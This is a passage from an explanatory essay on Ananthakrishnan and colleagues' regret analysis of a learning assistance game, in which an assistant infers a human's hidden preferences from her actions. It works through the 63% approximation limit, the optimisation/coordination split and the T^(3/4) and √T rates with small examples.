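Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask what the two players can achieve if both learn. In each of T rounds, the human sees a new preference θ_t, which the assistant can't see, and takes one of M_H actions. The assistant sees her action and replies with one of its M_A actions, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in the standard assistance game, this assistant sees the reward, so it can learn by trial and error how to reply to each of her actions.

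With N possible preferences, a human policy assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy assigns a reply to each human action. The number of pairs is

M_H^N × M_A^(M_H).

With 4 preferences and 3 actions each, this is 3⁴ × 3³ = 81 × 27 = 2,187. Assistance regret compares what the players earned with what the best of these pairs would have earned on the same sequence of preferences:

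Regret_c = c × max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r(π_H,t, π_A,t; θ_t).

The maximum is over all fixed pairs (π_H, π_A), and the players use policies π_H,t and π_A,t in round t. The factor c is 1 for the full benchmark and lower for a more lenient one.

Suppose that in 100 rounds she wants coffee 40 times, tea 30 times, milk 20 times and juice 10 times. She has three buttons, and the assistant can bring coffee, tea or milk but not juice. Each correct drink earns 1. The best pair of policies uses one button for each of those three drinks and earns 90. If the players earned 70 while working out what the buttons mean, their regret is 90 − 70 = 20 for c = 1. For c = 0.632 it is 56.9 − 70 = −13.1, which means they beat the more lenient benchmark.

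### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

The lenient measure matters because the theorems use c = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. This figure comes from an argument about the maximum coverage problem in the cooking section, where the assistant chooses one reply for each of the human's k signals to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Suppose the assistant chooses the replies one at a time, always taking the one that satisfies the most additional preferences. At each step, the best policy's k replies would together make up the assistant's remaining shortfall from that policy, so at least one of them would make up at least 1/k of it. After k choices, the shortfall is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best policy's total. This limit is about 30% for three signals and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows.

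Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a similar property holds in general. They treat an assistant policy as a set of pairs, each a human action and the assistant's reply. For a given preference, a set is worth as much as its best pair, since the human will choose that one. For someone who wants coffee, adding a perfect pair to an empty set gains 1, but adding it to a set that already contains a pair worth 0.9 gains only 0.1. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and fast algorithms can find a set worth at least 63% of the best possible value, even when each human action may have only one reply.

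As mentioned in the first section, they proved that no fast algorithm can do better. Unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, the regret of such an algorithm for any c above 1 − 1/e (about 63%) either grows almost in proportion to T or becomes impractically large as the game grows. An algorithm that beat this limit could also settle hard coverage problems. One would run it on a game built from the coverage problem and check whether any pair of policies it tried scored above 63%.

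This limit matters only when there are too many pairs to search. A computer can easily score all 2,187 pairs after every round.

The value of a 63% guarantee depends on the game. In the button game, an assistant that ignores the buttons earns half of the optimum, so the players have to communicate to meet the guarantee. In the office-supplies game, always making 50 of each item earns about 74% of what the best pair earns, so an assistant could meet the guarantee without learning what the human wants.

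### Splitting the regret in two

The main idea in the algorithm is that the human imagines a planner who chooses both policies. After each round, the planner looks at the preferences so far and picks a pair (π*_H, π*_A). The human plays π*_H. The assistant can't see the planner's choice, so it plays whatever it has learned, π_A. Adding and subtracting the planner's reward splits the regret into two parts:

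Regret = [c × best pair − planner's pair] + [planner's pair − (π*_H with π_A)].

The first bracket is the optimisation loss, which would arise even if a single controller chose both players' actions. The second is the coordination loss, which arises because the assistant is not following the planner's half of the plan.

To keep the coordination cost low, the assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, such as one for each button the human can press. These algorithms have low tracking regret, meaning that they do nearly as well as the best sequence of replies that changes only a limited number of times. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses the same measure for teammates who change strategy mid-game.

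Whenever the planner changes its choice, the assistant has to relearn something. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the conclusion a robot should draw from an action depends on the human's entire policy. If she starts to press the coffee button for milk as well, every press of that button means something new. The planner therefore has to change its choice rarely. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a learning method that usually keeps its previous choice. The method picks a plan at random from a weighted mixture, using random numbers drawn only once, at the start. If it drew new numbers every round, the plan would keep changing even when the mixture stayed the same.

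Ignoring logarithms and the size of the game, the planner changes its choice about √T times. An assistant that has to follow p changes has a tracking regret of about √(T × p), which here is √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). The regret from optimisation grows only as √T, so coordination dominates and the whole algorithm's regret grows as about T^(3/4). After 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round.

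### A code for changing the code

The players can reach the √T rate if the human can tell the assistant directly about each change. For this they need to share, before the game, a random string of her actions that means "new policy follows" and a mapping from sequences of her actions to assistant policies. Whenever the planner changes its choice, she plays the string and then the sequence for the new policy.

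When she and the assistant each have three actions, the assistant has 27 possible policies, so she can name one with three actions. For 10,000 rounds, the string needs 17 actions to keep the chance of it appearing by accident below 1 in 10,000. Each change therefore takes 20 rounds, during which her actions have nothing to do with what she wants. The assistant then switches to the new policy without trial and error.

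No algorithm can do better than √T in general. Even if the human has only one possible action and there is nothing to coordinate, the assistant needs that much trial and error to learn which reply is best. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the players can reach √T without sharing anything beforehand. The faster rate thus relies on a small version of the advance agreement that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed for the optimal pair in 2016. The players have to agree on a way to announce what each action means, though not on the meanings themselves.

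These rates describe how the regret grows, but the bounds themselves are large. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the lenient regret can never exceed 63% of T. The theorems leave out a constant factor. If it were 1, with three actions each, the T^(3/4) bound would drop below this maximum only after several billion rounds, and the √T bound only after more than ten million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary, and the algorithms may do far better in practice, but they report no experiments.

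The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences be fixed before the game starts. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing how the players had acted so far, it could always pick one they were likely to miscommunicate. With 4 preferences and 3 human actions, the players could then lose a quarter of a point per round forever, whatever learning method they used. Real preferences aren't chosen by an adversary, but they do respond to what the assistant does. For example, someone whose assistant has made them coffee all week may want tea.

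### What the human has to do

The theorems require much more of the human than of the assistant. For the T^(3/4) rate, the assistant can use any algorithm with the best possible tracking regret, and it needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. The human has to follow a specific procedure. She keeps a record of every preference she has had, knows what every pair of actions would have earned under each one, updates a weighted mixture of joint plans after every round, and follows her half of the current plan even while the assistant is responding badly to it. She can't do this in her head, and if she gave her preferences to a program that runs the procedure, the program could pass them straight to the assistant, which would then have no need to infer them.

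The guarantee therefore describes what two learners could achieve, and it doesn't predict how well an assistant will do with real users, who may stick to a habit or change plans whenever something goes wrong. The assistant still has low tracking regret whatever the user does, as long as the best replies don't change too often, so over time it comes close to a best response to the user's actual actions.

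But this doesn't account for the actions she would have taken with a different assistant. If the human in the four-cell game plays B out of habit, the assistant learns to reply with B, and they earn 6 of a possible 10 points each round. Its tracking regret is close to zero, but its assistance regret grows by 4 points a round. Assistance regret keeps growing even by the lenient measure, because 63% of 10 is slightly more than 6.
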